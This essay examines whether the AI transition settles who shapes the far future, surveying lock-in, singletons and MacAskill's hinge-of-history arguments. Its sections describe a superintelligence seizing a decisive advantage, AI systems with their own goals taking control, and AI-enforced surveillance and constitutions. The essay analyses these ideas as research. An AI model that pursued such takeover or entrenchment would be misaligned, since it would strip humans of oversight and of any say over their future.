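# Whether the AI transition decides who can shape the later future

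## The question and the ideas it rests on

People who study the long-term future disagree about when its most important decisions will come. Some expect them after advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has arrived and people have begun to spread beyond the Earth, when more will be at stake and people will know more. Others often reply that the arrival of AI matters most, because whoever holds power afterwards will make those later decisions with the help of AI systems whose values somebody has already chosen.

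A *hinge* is a period in which decisions have unusually large effects on the long-term future. The *AI transition* is the period in which AI comes to match and then far exceed human abilities, and society reorganises around it. The disagreement is over whether the AI transition largely determines what happens at every later hinge.

### A decision about the stars

Suppose it is forty years after the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A conference meets to decide who may settle other star systems.

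The physics of this is less far-fetched than it sounds. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that about 10 billion galaxies lie within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. Accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. The probes need not carry people, only enough information and machinery to start an industry on arrival, and they could reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade. (William MacAskill is a philosopher at Forethought, a research group on AI strategy, and a good deal of this debate runs through his work.)

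More tentatively, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a star system is much easier to defend than to capture. An attacker has to cross an enormous distance, and a defender could surround the system with dust that would wreck anything arriving near the speed of light. They know of no standard treatment of the question, and popular portrayals of interstellar war usually favour whoever strikes first. But if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, whatever division the conference produces could last indefinitely. Nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* treats decisions about who owns them as decisions about almost everything that will ever happen.

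That makes the conference sound like the real hinge. But who is sitting at the table, and who chose them?

MacAskill discusses some possible rules for allocating the stars in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Under "finders keepers", they go to whichever groups are most powerful when the first ships leave. Under an auction, they go to the richest bidders. The conference might prefer some principled formula, but the outcome would then depend heavily on who wrote the formula and whether they got it right. Under each rule, control of the new territory reflects an earlier distribution of power, wealth or opinion.

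The earlier distribution may itself be quite recent. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes how a project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could turn into something like a world government without anyone planning it. The project has to decide what its AI is aligned with, and the obvious default is that its own governing board has final authority. If superintelligent labour soon makes up more than 99% of the economy, that board could decide what happens next in the world, including whether to hand power back. A country or company could also outgrow everyone else without using force by being first to build industry in space, where there is roughly a billion times as much solar energy as reaches the Earth. Forty years on, the delegates might be the people who won these contests, their chosen heirs, or AI systems acting for them.

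*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario by a forecasting group, has an epilogue on how the galaxies are divided. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that because the epilogue lets people sell their claims, wealth held when AGI arrives can become permanent ownership of space. By the critic's account, any later conference would then be largely a meeting of existing owners. The critic would instead allot the first 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of space to a later competition or civic process, so someone who owned nothing when AGI arrived might still have a chance at a share.

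As of December 2026, an AI transition looks more likely than not within the working lives of people now in their thirties. MacAskill's essay on path-dependence cites forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus, which in August 2025 put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years, though he admitted that the best-scoring forecasters did not share many of his views. These estimates date from 2025, and AI has moved fast since, so they probably err on the late side. *AI 2040*, from AI Futures Project, describes superintelligence arriving in 2040 because the American and Chinese governments act to delay it; otherwise it would have come in 2030. That scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast.

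### Parfit's hinge

The modern form of the idea comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", citing the speed of scientific change and humanity's coming power to transform its surroundings, itself and its successors. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he suggested that this might be the most critical period in the history of the universe, since there seemed to be no other intelligent beings in sight and only humans could found a galaxy-wide civilisation.

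MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that Parfit never really argued for this in print. Parfit's hinge, "the next few centuries", is also long enough to include both the arrival of AI and the conference on the stars, so one can agree with him entirely and still have no view on which matters more.

MacAskill knows of two worldviews that might lead someone to the hinge claim. People who hold either one judge events impartially and assume that most of what matters lies in the very distant future.

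He calls one the *Time of Perils* view, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity can now destroy itself, but is not yet wise enough to restrain itself or spread across enough planets to be hard to wipe out. This makes the present a hinge only if the risk is unusually high now and people can do something about it. If the risk will be higher later, the later period may matter more, and if it stays high for ever, there is no long future to protect.

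The other is the *Value Lock-In* view, which holds that some future technology will let the agents alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. MacAskill associates it mainly with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI, who think the technology will be AI smarter than any human. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that the first such system might well gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others, and that its goals would then determine what happens to every resource within humanity's reach.

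Only the Value Lock-In view is directly about who can shape the later future, though the other views differ from it less than they seem to. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, it is more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day occupy this part of the cosmos. If these guesses are anywhere near right, even human extinction would affect who acts later more than whether anyone does.

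### Influentialness

MacAskill replaces the vague term "most important" with *influentialness*, which is how much expected good a unit of resources can do at a given time if someone spends it directly instead of investing it. He wants to help altruists decide whether to spend now or invest. At a 5% real return, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so an altruist who cares about the far future needs a strong reason to spend now, such as the present being unusually influential.

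The measure counts what people could do in expectation, not what they actually do. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics was highly influential, even if they said nothing. The measure also depends on what people know. If you have a 60% chance of using the money well and a later person who knows more has an 80% chance, it is better to pass the money on, as long as doing so loses less than a fifth of the value of success.

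MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who has the chance to shape the whole human future but no way of finding out. That person lives at what he calls a *pivotal* time, but not an influential one, because influence in his sense depends on knowledge. The AI transition might likewise fix nearly everything that follows, while the people living through it have little idea which of their acts will help. So one could consistently hold that the transition decides the later future and that a donor today should save the money.

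In 2020 MacAskill concluded that people alive now are probably not among the most influential who will ever live, mainly because so few of a vast number of people can be, and because later people should know more. He has since changed his mind about method and about AI, though this doesn't affect the definition of influentialness. He told 80,000 Hours that reasoning from the details of how things work had worked better than reasoning from long-run averages on the coronavirus, solar power and AI progress, and that the evidence about AI had improved a lot.

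### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

The Value Lock-In view also needs a sharper account of lock-in. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord used the term for a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. This leaves open whom the change must be almost impossible for. A society of minds built to dislike a certain change could, in a sense, make that change but never will.

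Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, avoid the problem by defining lock-in in terms of probabilities. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain beforehand and a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial chance afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course. Human extinction qualifies, as does a case in which separate groups send colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, even though no one's values have prevailed. *Global value lock-in* is the narrower case in which all powerful actors end up with values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. They concede that this definition does not separate a rash decision to freeze society from the steadiness of people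 who have thought hard and would still listen to a new argument.

MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available, but he finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests that change is impossible. In the cases that worry him most, the people in power shape a society in a certain way and keep doing so indefinitely. They could change it at any time but never will.

MacAskill prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*. An effect counts if it could easily not have happened, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes the expected value of the future, even the very distant future. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence, its form of government might change completely over the following centuries, so that no particular institution was locked in. Which country dominated could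 still make a lasting and predictable difference.

### The dominance claim

The *settlement* is the distribution of power, rights and resources in place after the AI transition, together with the rules for changing that distribution. The *incumbents* are the people, states, companies or AI systems that hold power under the settlement. The *dominance claim* is that the outcome of the AI transition determines most of what happens at every later hinge.

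1. Those who hold power at a later hinge decide what happens there, relying on AI systems to advise them and carry out their decisions.
2. The AI transition selects who will hold that power.
3. The AI transition also sets the values of the AI systems on which they will rely.
4. So the AI transition decides most of what happens at later hinges.

*The Choice Transition*, an essay on the forces that have shaped history, holds that once some agent or coalition becomes good enough at steering the world over the long term, it can restrict later forces to those it endorses. The coalition could be a well-informed liberal democracy, so the idea doesn't require a dictator or a single machine.

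Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Knowing who will be at the conference and what they valued forty years earlier tells you what they will decide only if those facts determine their decisions. If they are open to new arguments, or have to bargain with people who have since gained a say, the transition has settled who attends but left much of the outcome undecided. The premises also have to hold for the whole period between the transition and the later hinge, which might be decades or millions of years. Much the same could have been said of earlier upheavals, so defenders of the claim need to explain why this one would constrain later decisions when most did not. They answer that past rulers died and could not copy their judgement into their institutions, and that AI may remove both limits.

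The dominance claim also depends on the word "most". MacAskill, who has probably done more than anyone to argue that events this century could have permanent effects, expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third over the century. He attributes the majority of that fall to causes other than extinction or AI taking control from humans. The figure is an average, so nearly everything could be settled in some worlds and little in many others. It also covers the whole century, which on his timeline may include the first claims on other stars as well as the AI transition. Still, a third is well short of most, so one can believe in persistent path-dependence and think the AI transition is a crucial turning point without accepting the dominance claim.

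People who take the argument seriously fall roughly into three groups. Some accept it and conclude that the AI transition deserves the most attention because it settles who acts afterwards. Others think later decision makers will stay free to choose. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) supports this view by arguing that markets and democratic institutions, suitably adapted, can keep correcting errors into the far future. A third group, which often includes MacAskill, thinks the transition could either settle who acts afterwards or leave later decision makers free to choose. This group wants to use the transition to keep later decisions open, for example by delaying claims on resources in space and giving new global institutions an expiry date.

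## The case that the AI transition settles who acts afterwards

The AI transition would most obviously decide every later turning point if somebody won it outright. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known argument that somebody might, which is that even a short lead gives a large advantage when progress is very fast.

### What a short lead could be worth

Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, that whether the first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead, which is rarely enough for conquest.

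If an AI project's capability doubles every year, a three-month lead puts it about 19% ahead of a rival on the same path. If capability doubles every week, the same three months contain thirteen doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. The rival may have begun its own rapid growth and still be too far behind to compete when the leader reaches superintelligence.

Bostrom expects growth of this kind because an AI that can improve its own intelligence also becomes better at improving it. As MacAskill describes this view, such a system might need only days or weeks to become more intelligent than all of humanity combined. What happens to everything within reach would then depend on its makers' preferences if they control it, and on its own goals if they don't. So the argument doesn't depend on whether anyone succeeds in making AI safe, because that affects only who or what ends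 up in control.

Those who have a decisive advantage may not use it. For a few years after 1945 only the United States had atomic weapons, and it didn't use them to take over the world. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be less hesitant than a human group, partly because it might be less averse to risk. A government offered an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably decline, but an AI that cared only about how many resources it could expect to control might accept.

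If the winner does use its advantage, the result is what Bostrom calls a *singleton* in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a world order in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions, can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies that affect its security, and the singleton might then be stable forever. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and that most people hardly noticed.

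Even a mild singleton would remove some checks on bad government, because it would have no neighbours. A state that ruins its economy today may lose its people to emigration or its territory to invaders, and its neighbours' success may encourage reformers at home. A singleton also wouldn't need to be very clever to use its position. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the book's next chapter, reports that human intelligence would be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, provided that whoever had it was patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and unopposed. By that estimate, humanity is already intelligent enough to settle the stars but lacks the necessary unity and caution. The stakes are large because the reachable matter and energy could support at least 10^85 computational operations, equivalent to about 10^58 emulated human lives.

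Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a dissenting passage for Grace's guide, doubts that one small group would get this far. New technologies usually spread. A small group does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, and it can normally earn more by selling its invention than by hoarding it. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and even that would give it only a modest share of world output. He thinks such a jump is conceivable but unlikely. Governments might also seize the assets of a firm that did become economically dominant.

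This is a good objection to the picture of a basement project ruling the world, but it is weaker against a large company or a state. Christiano was writing in 2014, and leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars a year. A project with $100 billion would need a hundredfold jump to reach the same output. If a government seized the leading project, there might still be a winner, though a different one. Christiano also agrees with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. They disagree mainly about how abrupt the changes will be.

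### Choosing one's successors

*The Choice Transition* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a race. It treats history as a succession of forces, where a force is whatever features most in a good explanation of events. The main force was physics ten billion years ago, biological evolution ten million years ago, and the spread of culture ten thousand years ago. Each gave rise to the next without foresight.

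People have used foresight to eradicate smallpox and frame constitutions, but they still guide events badly on the largest scale. The modern world, with its nuclear weapons, social media and climate change, is probably not what people in the 1870s hoped to leave to their great-great-grandchildren. The essay attributes this to poor understanding of long-run effects, weak concern about them and failures of coordination. All three are matters of degree. An agent or coalition that overcame them and had enough power could decide which new ideologies, technologies or rivals to allow. The essay calls this change the Choice Transition and argues that some agent or group of agents will very likely go through it eventually. It predicts that nobody would reverse the change, barring something like an alien invasion.

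The AI transition could settle who shapes the later future in several ways. AI could improve forecasts and make agreements easier, for example by letting parties negotiate through temporary AI agents that have access to each side's secrets and that both sides delete afterwards. Automation could concentrate power, because elites who no longer need workers' cooperation have less reason to share power with them. AI systems could also do some or all of the steering themselves.

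C. S. Lewis saw the same prospect in *The Abolition of Man* and disliked it. In a passage the essay quotes, he wrote that if one generation really could make its descendants what it pleased, "all men who live after it are the patients of that power". Those descendants might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have decided how they were to use them. Lewis reached a position very close to the dominance claim without any theory of AI.

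The essay acknowledges that AI might instead make steering harder. If businesses run by AI competed far more fiercely than human-run ones, anyone who diverted effort to a broader purpose could lose out. The essay tentatively suggests that the people or systems behind those businesses would eventually negotiate an end to this. Elias Schmied, a blogger who commented on the essay, thinks it still understates the difficulty. Permanent steering would mean controlling all competition, including competition among ideas in the steering body's own deliberations. Learning may itself require people to try many things and keep what works, in which case any society that still wants to learn could be changed by forces that nobody chose.

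### Keeping a mind on file

*AGI and Lock-in* tries to explain how an arrangement could outlast the people who made it by millions of years, which Bostrom's argument and *The Choice Transition* don't explain in much detail. It claims that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any set of values for that long. The first requirement is an accurate record of those values.

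Writing lets people influence the distant future, but only crudely. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral problem raised by a new technology, because they didn't write down enough of their views. With AGI, an institution could preserve a whole mind and ask it new questions. The mind could be a software emulation of a particular human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the institution's founders and held a huge amount of data about them. Its instructions could be to keep decisions democratic, ban certain weapons, honour a particular religion, or do whatever some group of people would have wanted.

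Stored data decays as stray errors flip individual bits. The basic remedy is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. In a comment on the report, one of its authors worked out how many copies a petabyte of data would need to survive a billion years. The calculation uses a daily reset and an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10^-11 per bit per day. With one copy, a bit has about a 0.4% chance of lasting unchanged. With three copies, an error survives only if at least two copies fail on the same day. This is very rare for any one bit, but around a million bits in the petabyte would still go wrong. With five copies, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

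The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. An earthquake can destroy all five copies at once, so the institution would also need backups elsewhere. Suppose that each of five sites has a 0.1% chance of disaster on any given day, and that someone replaces a lost site within a day. The chance that at least one site is working on every day of the billion years is then about 99.96%. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes of storage to protect one petabyte of data. A reader asked whether a civilisation that gave 96% of its storage to redundancy would lose out to less careful rivals. It might if it protected everything this way, but protecting only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision makers, would take little storage.

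A mind that answers questions has to run as well as sit in storage, and errors can accumulate from one step of a computation to the next. To limit these errors, an institution could have several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result. If *k* machines perform each step, the chance that the majority gets it wrong falls exponentially with *k*, roughly as e^(-ck), where *c* depends on how reliable the machines are. Over *w* steps, the expected number of wrong steps is therefore about *w* × e^(-ck). To hold that number constant as *w* grows, *k* has to grow only in proportion to log *w*, so the total work grows as *w* log *w*. A computation of a trillion steps needs at most twice as many machines per step as one of a million. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed this method in 1952, and later schemes improve on it.

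All this protects data and calculations from hardware faults, but it doesn't stop a mind from changing its views by correctly processing something new, which is a harder problem. The part of the argument about hardware faults is still the least open to dispute, since most of it is ordinary engineering.

### Doing without supporters

A perfect record of the founders' wishes is no use if nobody carries them out. Rulers have always had to rely on soldiers, police and officials with their own aims, and many have fallen because essential supporters launched a coup or declined to stop one.

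*AGI and Lock-in* proposes that an institution could use AGI to do all of this work, including commanding the army, gathering information, producing energy and running the administration. A government that did so wouldn't need people to do anything, so they could no longer bring it down by striking or ignoring its orders and would have to attack it.

The AI systems would have to be loyal, and people currently understand how to predict and control advanced AI less well than how to predict and control each other. But the report argues that an institution seeking lock-in faces an easier version of this problem than AI companies do. It doesn't need systems much more intelligent than humans. If it is already dominant, it can ban rival systems, which lets it use slow, expensive ones and study them for as long as it likes. The systems' values also don't have to match the founders' exactly. Founders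 might prefer an AI that mostly agreed with them to an endless line of human heirs, each of whom might agree a little less.

Loyal systems might still change as they learn. An institution could respond by consulting a freshly restored copy of the original AI, or by having many systems vote. According to the report, it is more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate any internal drift the institution wanted to prevent.

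If nobody solves the problem of loyalty, there would be no stable institution serving human founders, but human politics probably wouldn't carry on as before either. According to the report, AI systems with goals of their own would more likely end up ruling the world. That would be bad for nearly everyone, but the AI transition would still have decided who acts afterwards.

### Keeping rivals out

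Outsiders have ended many regimes that were secure at home. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without attacking it. Japan had almost given up guns but returned to them after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

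*AGI and Lock-in* therefore considers a *dominant institution*, one with uncontested military and economic power, any number of reliably loyal AI systems, and a determination to stay in control. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or becoming similarly powerful. It would also have to stop them from leaving to found a civilisation beyond its reach, unless it already held all the accessible resources in space. It probably wouldn't need to censor ideas, since a discontented public couldn't threaten it.

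At the extreme, it could assign an AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips at least roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or around $88,000 a year for each watcher. The price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. At that rate, the same computing power would cost between about $300 and $15,000 a year a decade later, in a society that might be far richer. According to the report, much lighter surveillance would probably be enough, though it describes its discussion of the minimum as speculative.

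Natural disasters don't seem to be a serious threat to such an institution. One estimate puts the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust, and machines running on nuclear power could survive that. The report treats cybersecurity as a greater concern, because a very centralised world might be open to attacks that would do less damage to a divided one. Another possible threat is alien civilisations, which might be stronger than any from Earth, though the first meeting is probably billions of years away.

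An institution that could defeat any revolution might still let people vote it out. Its stability would then protect the voting system and leave policies open to change. The report also notes that an institution's values could conflict. An institution might want to keep power, obey its population and avoid interfering with what people believe. If a new technology led the population to want a different institution, the existing one would have to give up one of the three.

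### A constitution that enforces itself

In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill combines these pieces in an example. Suppose that after AGI arrives, a hegemon (a country, company, alliance or world government) wants a particular constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal, then gives that AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country directly. Or the hegemon might build every military and police robot to obey the constitution, to refer doubtful cases to the AGI, and to prevent anyone from building robots with other loyalties.

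The hegemon stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it. Over time, the systems that do the daily work will learn and change. The hegemon can reload the original AGI and ask it whether they are still following the constitution as its authors meant it. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

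A single country could do the same within its own borders. Its constitution would shape the long-term future if the country later became the hegemon or kept a share of world power.

Two rival powers could also use the method to make a treaty that neither could break. Both would build their military and police systems to obey the treaty, and each would need a way to check that the other had done so. Checking would depend on people becoming able to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, which MacAskill thinks possible in principle. The treaty would appeal to both sides because it would spare them the damage of war and economic conflict. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that rational enemies sometimes fight because neither can trust the other to keep a promise, and that an AI both had designed and armed to enforce their compromise could remove that reason for fighting.

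The treaty matters to the dominance claim because it covers a world in which no single actor comes to rule everything. Many people doubt that any actor will, and one of the report's authors agreed with a commenter that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. But he also saw a real chance that the competitors would agree to set up a stable compromise institution, or that each would make itself stable while strong defences kept the balance between them. In either case, the powers that survived the transition would still make the decisions at the next hinge, and newcomers would need their permission to join.

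MacAskill's steps are most plausible for rules that are easy to check, such as a ban on a weapon. A constitution that promises liberty or equality needs far more interpretation, and the original AGI would have to learn about a world its makers never imagined before it could give a useful answer. The example is least convincing about how well the AGI would do this.

### What the argument claims

*AGI and Lock-in* treats its claims about preserving information and fending off rivals as solid, but it is less sure that AI systems would go on faithfully carrying out their instructions. It finds no credible objection to complete stability, but it can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

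They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology if it had to, and a stagnant society has few reasons to change its values. To last longer, it would have to leave Earth and might encounter aliens or unknown physics. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They consider the case for at least taking that possibility seriously fairly robust, and put the probability that it is feasible at 20% or more.

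These figures are about whether anyone could build such an institution, not whether anyone will. The report doesn't claim that stability would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, that it would be a good thing, or that the long-term future depends heavily on what happens now. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution with a goal they couldn't later change, and perhaps most people would come to similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough.

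Values might settle down without anyone planning it, once there were no major technologies left to invent, people had stopped dying of old age, and AI could serve any goal equally well. The report therefore does not claim that stability would take great effort.

One commenter replied that knowing lock-in is feasible is of little use unless you also know how much value it would sacrifice. If the only way to lock something in would waste 99% of the universe's potential value, the waste matters more than the possibility. This seems right for founders who care about what the distant future contains, but less so for a ruler who mainly wants to stay in power and might be satisfied with 1% of the universe.

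### Why people might do it

The dominance claim requires that people use this power, and the most general reason to expect that they will is mathematical. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At one chance in a thousand per year, the probability passes 50% within 700 years and 99.99% within 10,000. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that if such states ever became permanently very unlikely, society would already have stabilised itself to some extent by ruling them out. The argument gives good reason to expect that something will eventually become fixed, but it doesn't show that this will happen during the AI transition, so the case also needs reasons for people to act early.

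Some rulers would plainly want to make their choices permanent. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but one and put up monuments with names meaning that they would last for ever. After his death the old religion returned, and people pulled down many of the monuments. Gentler groups also have motives for wanting permanence. Libertarians might want permanent limits on interference with individuals. People who had no idea what the future should look like might still want to guarantee good conditions for working it out. Nearly everyone might agree that some things, such as the use of a weapon that could end civilisation, must never happen.

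AGI might also make stability affordable. In a very rich society, people who mainly want a comfortable life could pay for it and hardly notice the expense. People who care about how space resources are used would have even more reason to pay. According to the report, getting groups to agree is a bigger obstacle than money, though AI-enforced treaties might help.

Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak Point in "Most Important Century"*, suggests that after dramatic advances in science, some government might also decide that it prefers things as they are. Governments today have reason to put up with change because it tends to make life better. Those advances would give them far more control over the world while perhaps leaving less to improve.

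Rulers might also need more stability to survive. If AI sped up technology and politics enough, a single year could contain as many wars and shifts of power as a human lifetime does now. Leaders who wanted to be safe until they died of old age would have to make society much more stable than it would otherwise be, perhaps with central enforcement of treaties and constant checks on important AI systems. Once they had done that, making the stability last much longer might take little extra effort. MacAskill likewise expects surveillance to spread during a burst of AI progress because it would help prevent catastrophes such as attacks with new bioweapons, and it would also protect whoever was in charge.

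MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that some people will try to control the future once they can, because people in power have often tried to entrench themselves or their beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. Stalin's Great Terror killed about a million. Well-meaning people might be tempted too, because whatever you value, you can protect it better if you stay in power. A liberal who left the future open would risk fascists one day controlling it.

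These examples are good evidence that incumbents will try to keep rivals out, but weaker evidence that they will want to bind themselves. Innocent and Stalin destroyed their opponents but kept their own freedom to change course, and a ruler with an AGI might well do the same.

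## The case that later decision makers stay free to choose

A common objection is that the effects of anything done now will "wash out" over a long enough time. Forethought's essay on path-dependence tries to answer it, but people who raise it can mean either of two opposite things. They may mean that rulers and beliefs will keep changing as they always have, so the winners of the AI transition will be replaced in turn and later people will have real choices. Or they may mean that history ends in the same place whoever wins, because competition or moral reflection will eventually push everyone there. In that case later people have hardly any real choices, but not because of the AI transition.

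### Five pictures of the long run

*AGI and Lock-in* begins with five claims about what intelligent life might do over the next millions or trillions of years. These claims help distinguish the two objections.

- A: Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years.
- B: Life spreads through the stars, and Darwinian pressure quickly turns it into whatever reproduces best.
- C: Moral reflection reliably leads intelligent beings to one particular goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
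- D: Nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose to do over the following thousand years.
- E: People can make many features of society last for millions or trillions of years, in many different forms, so early events decide which form lasts.

The long-run future is more or less fixed today if A, B or C is true, and will never be fixed if D is true. The dominance claim is true only if E is true and the decisive early events are those of the AI transition, rather than, say, something that happens three thousand years later.

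The report defends E only as a claim about what is possible. It considers D unlikely but accepts that someone could reasonably argue that A, B or C is the probable ending. Even if people could freeze society in many different forms, competition might push nearly every society to B before anyone did.

### Societies have always changed

Most of recorded history is evidence that later decision makers stay free to choose. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of agriculture, which brought people together in larger groups and probably led societies that had prized equality to accept hierarchy. Much later, the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

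Defenders of the dominance claim answer that future rulers, unlike past ones, may not have to die. The historical evidence on how much this would matter is mixed. Caplan thinks that when official ideology changed in the communist Soviet Union and China, the main reason by a wide margin was that new leaders had to replace old ones. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would have held power only about four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, and a cure for ageing would not by itself make regimes last.

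MacAskill answers the whole argument from past change by comparing history to a roulette wheel. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in a single slot, so its movement now is no reason to think it will never settle. He adds that the main causes of upheaval could soon disappear. Leaders have never been able to choose the next generation's values precisely or foresee most of the shocks that ruined their plans, but technology could let them do both.

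The roulette wheel comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats past change as proof of D. It provides little evidence about when change will end, since a ball that rolls for another ten thousand years also settles eventually. It also doesn't show that anyone can steer the outcome. A nudge affects where a roulette ball lands, but nobody can predict how, and MacAskill's own idea of persistent path-dependence requires predictable effects. His reasons for expecting upheaval to end early therefore matter more than the comparison.

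### Later people will know more

Even if the future will settle eventually, later people might be better placed to influence where. MacAskill argued for this in 2020 by induction from the past:

1. Comparable people have become more influential over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown.
2. Knowledge and opportunities should keep growing.
3. So the later people to whom anyone could pass resources today should be more influential still.

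MacAskill asks the reader to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 who has money and wants to do good with it. This person believes that witches can summon storms, that there are werewolves in Belgium, that piles of straw produce mice, and that a murdered body bleeds when the murderer comes near. They don't know that an asteroid could end civilisation, and couldn't stop one if they did. They also think slavery is natural and regard women and people of other religions as worth less than Christian men. He considers this moral ignorance the most important point. The best thing such a person could do for the distant future would probably be to leave the money to somebody in the twenty-first century.

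MacAskill thinks the comparison still holds for 1920 or 1970, though less clearly. Scientists worked out the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Philosophers began to study population ethics seriously only after Parfit's 1984 book, and MacAskill doubts that anyone would reliably have put preventing human extinction ahead of other causes without that work. Donors who cared only about their contemporaries faced the same trouble. In the 1920s they could not have bought cheap life-saving medicine for the world's poorest people, because the technology did not exist. Eradicating smallpox was an extraordinarily good use of money by the 1970s, but would have been hard to identify in advance.

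There is no obvious reason for this learning to stop now. People still don't know how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, or how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse. But MacAskill expects learning to slow eventually, and each generation that waits has less of the future left to affect, so at some point it makes sense to spend.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill, Mogensen (2022) argues that the induction is weaker than it looks. Nearly all of MacAskill's comparisons set the present against some earlier date. They don't show that people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200, so they could reflect an unusual present rather than a trend. Mogensen also questions how the argument treats causation and investment, which matters for whether coming first is itself an advantage.

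As an argument against the dominance claim, this is weakest in its second premise, which combines knowledge with opportunity. Later people might know far more than anyone does today and still have far fewer opportunities, because a self-enforcing constitution would constrain them however much they knew. MacAskill mentions one exception to the meagre opportunities of 1600, the chance to shape lasting values, for example through religious institutions. Defenders of the dominance claim think the AI transition offers the same chance on a much larger scale. The example of the European of 1600 therefore gives little evidence that later people will be able to choose, though it is good evidence that they would choose better if they could.

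### The odds of living at the hinge

MacAskill's other argument from 2020 starts from base rates. He suggests that, before looking at any evidence, you should think of yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. If *m* people out of *n* have some feature, your starting probability of having it is *m*/*n*. For example, if you live in Scotland, your starting probability of being among its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million.

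If people settled just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people at each as now live on Earth, about a trillion trillion people would be yet to live. The chance that we are among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would be one in 100 million. Raising even that chance to 10% would take evidence about ten million times as likely if we are among the million as if we are not. By MacAskill's reckoning, a randomised trial result that just reaches the usual standard of significance is only about three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. He didn't see how informal arguments about AI could be three million times stronger evidence than that.

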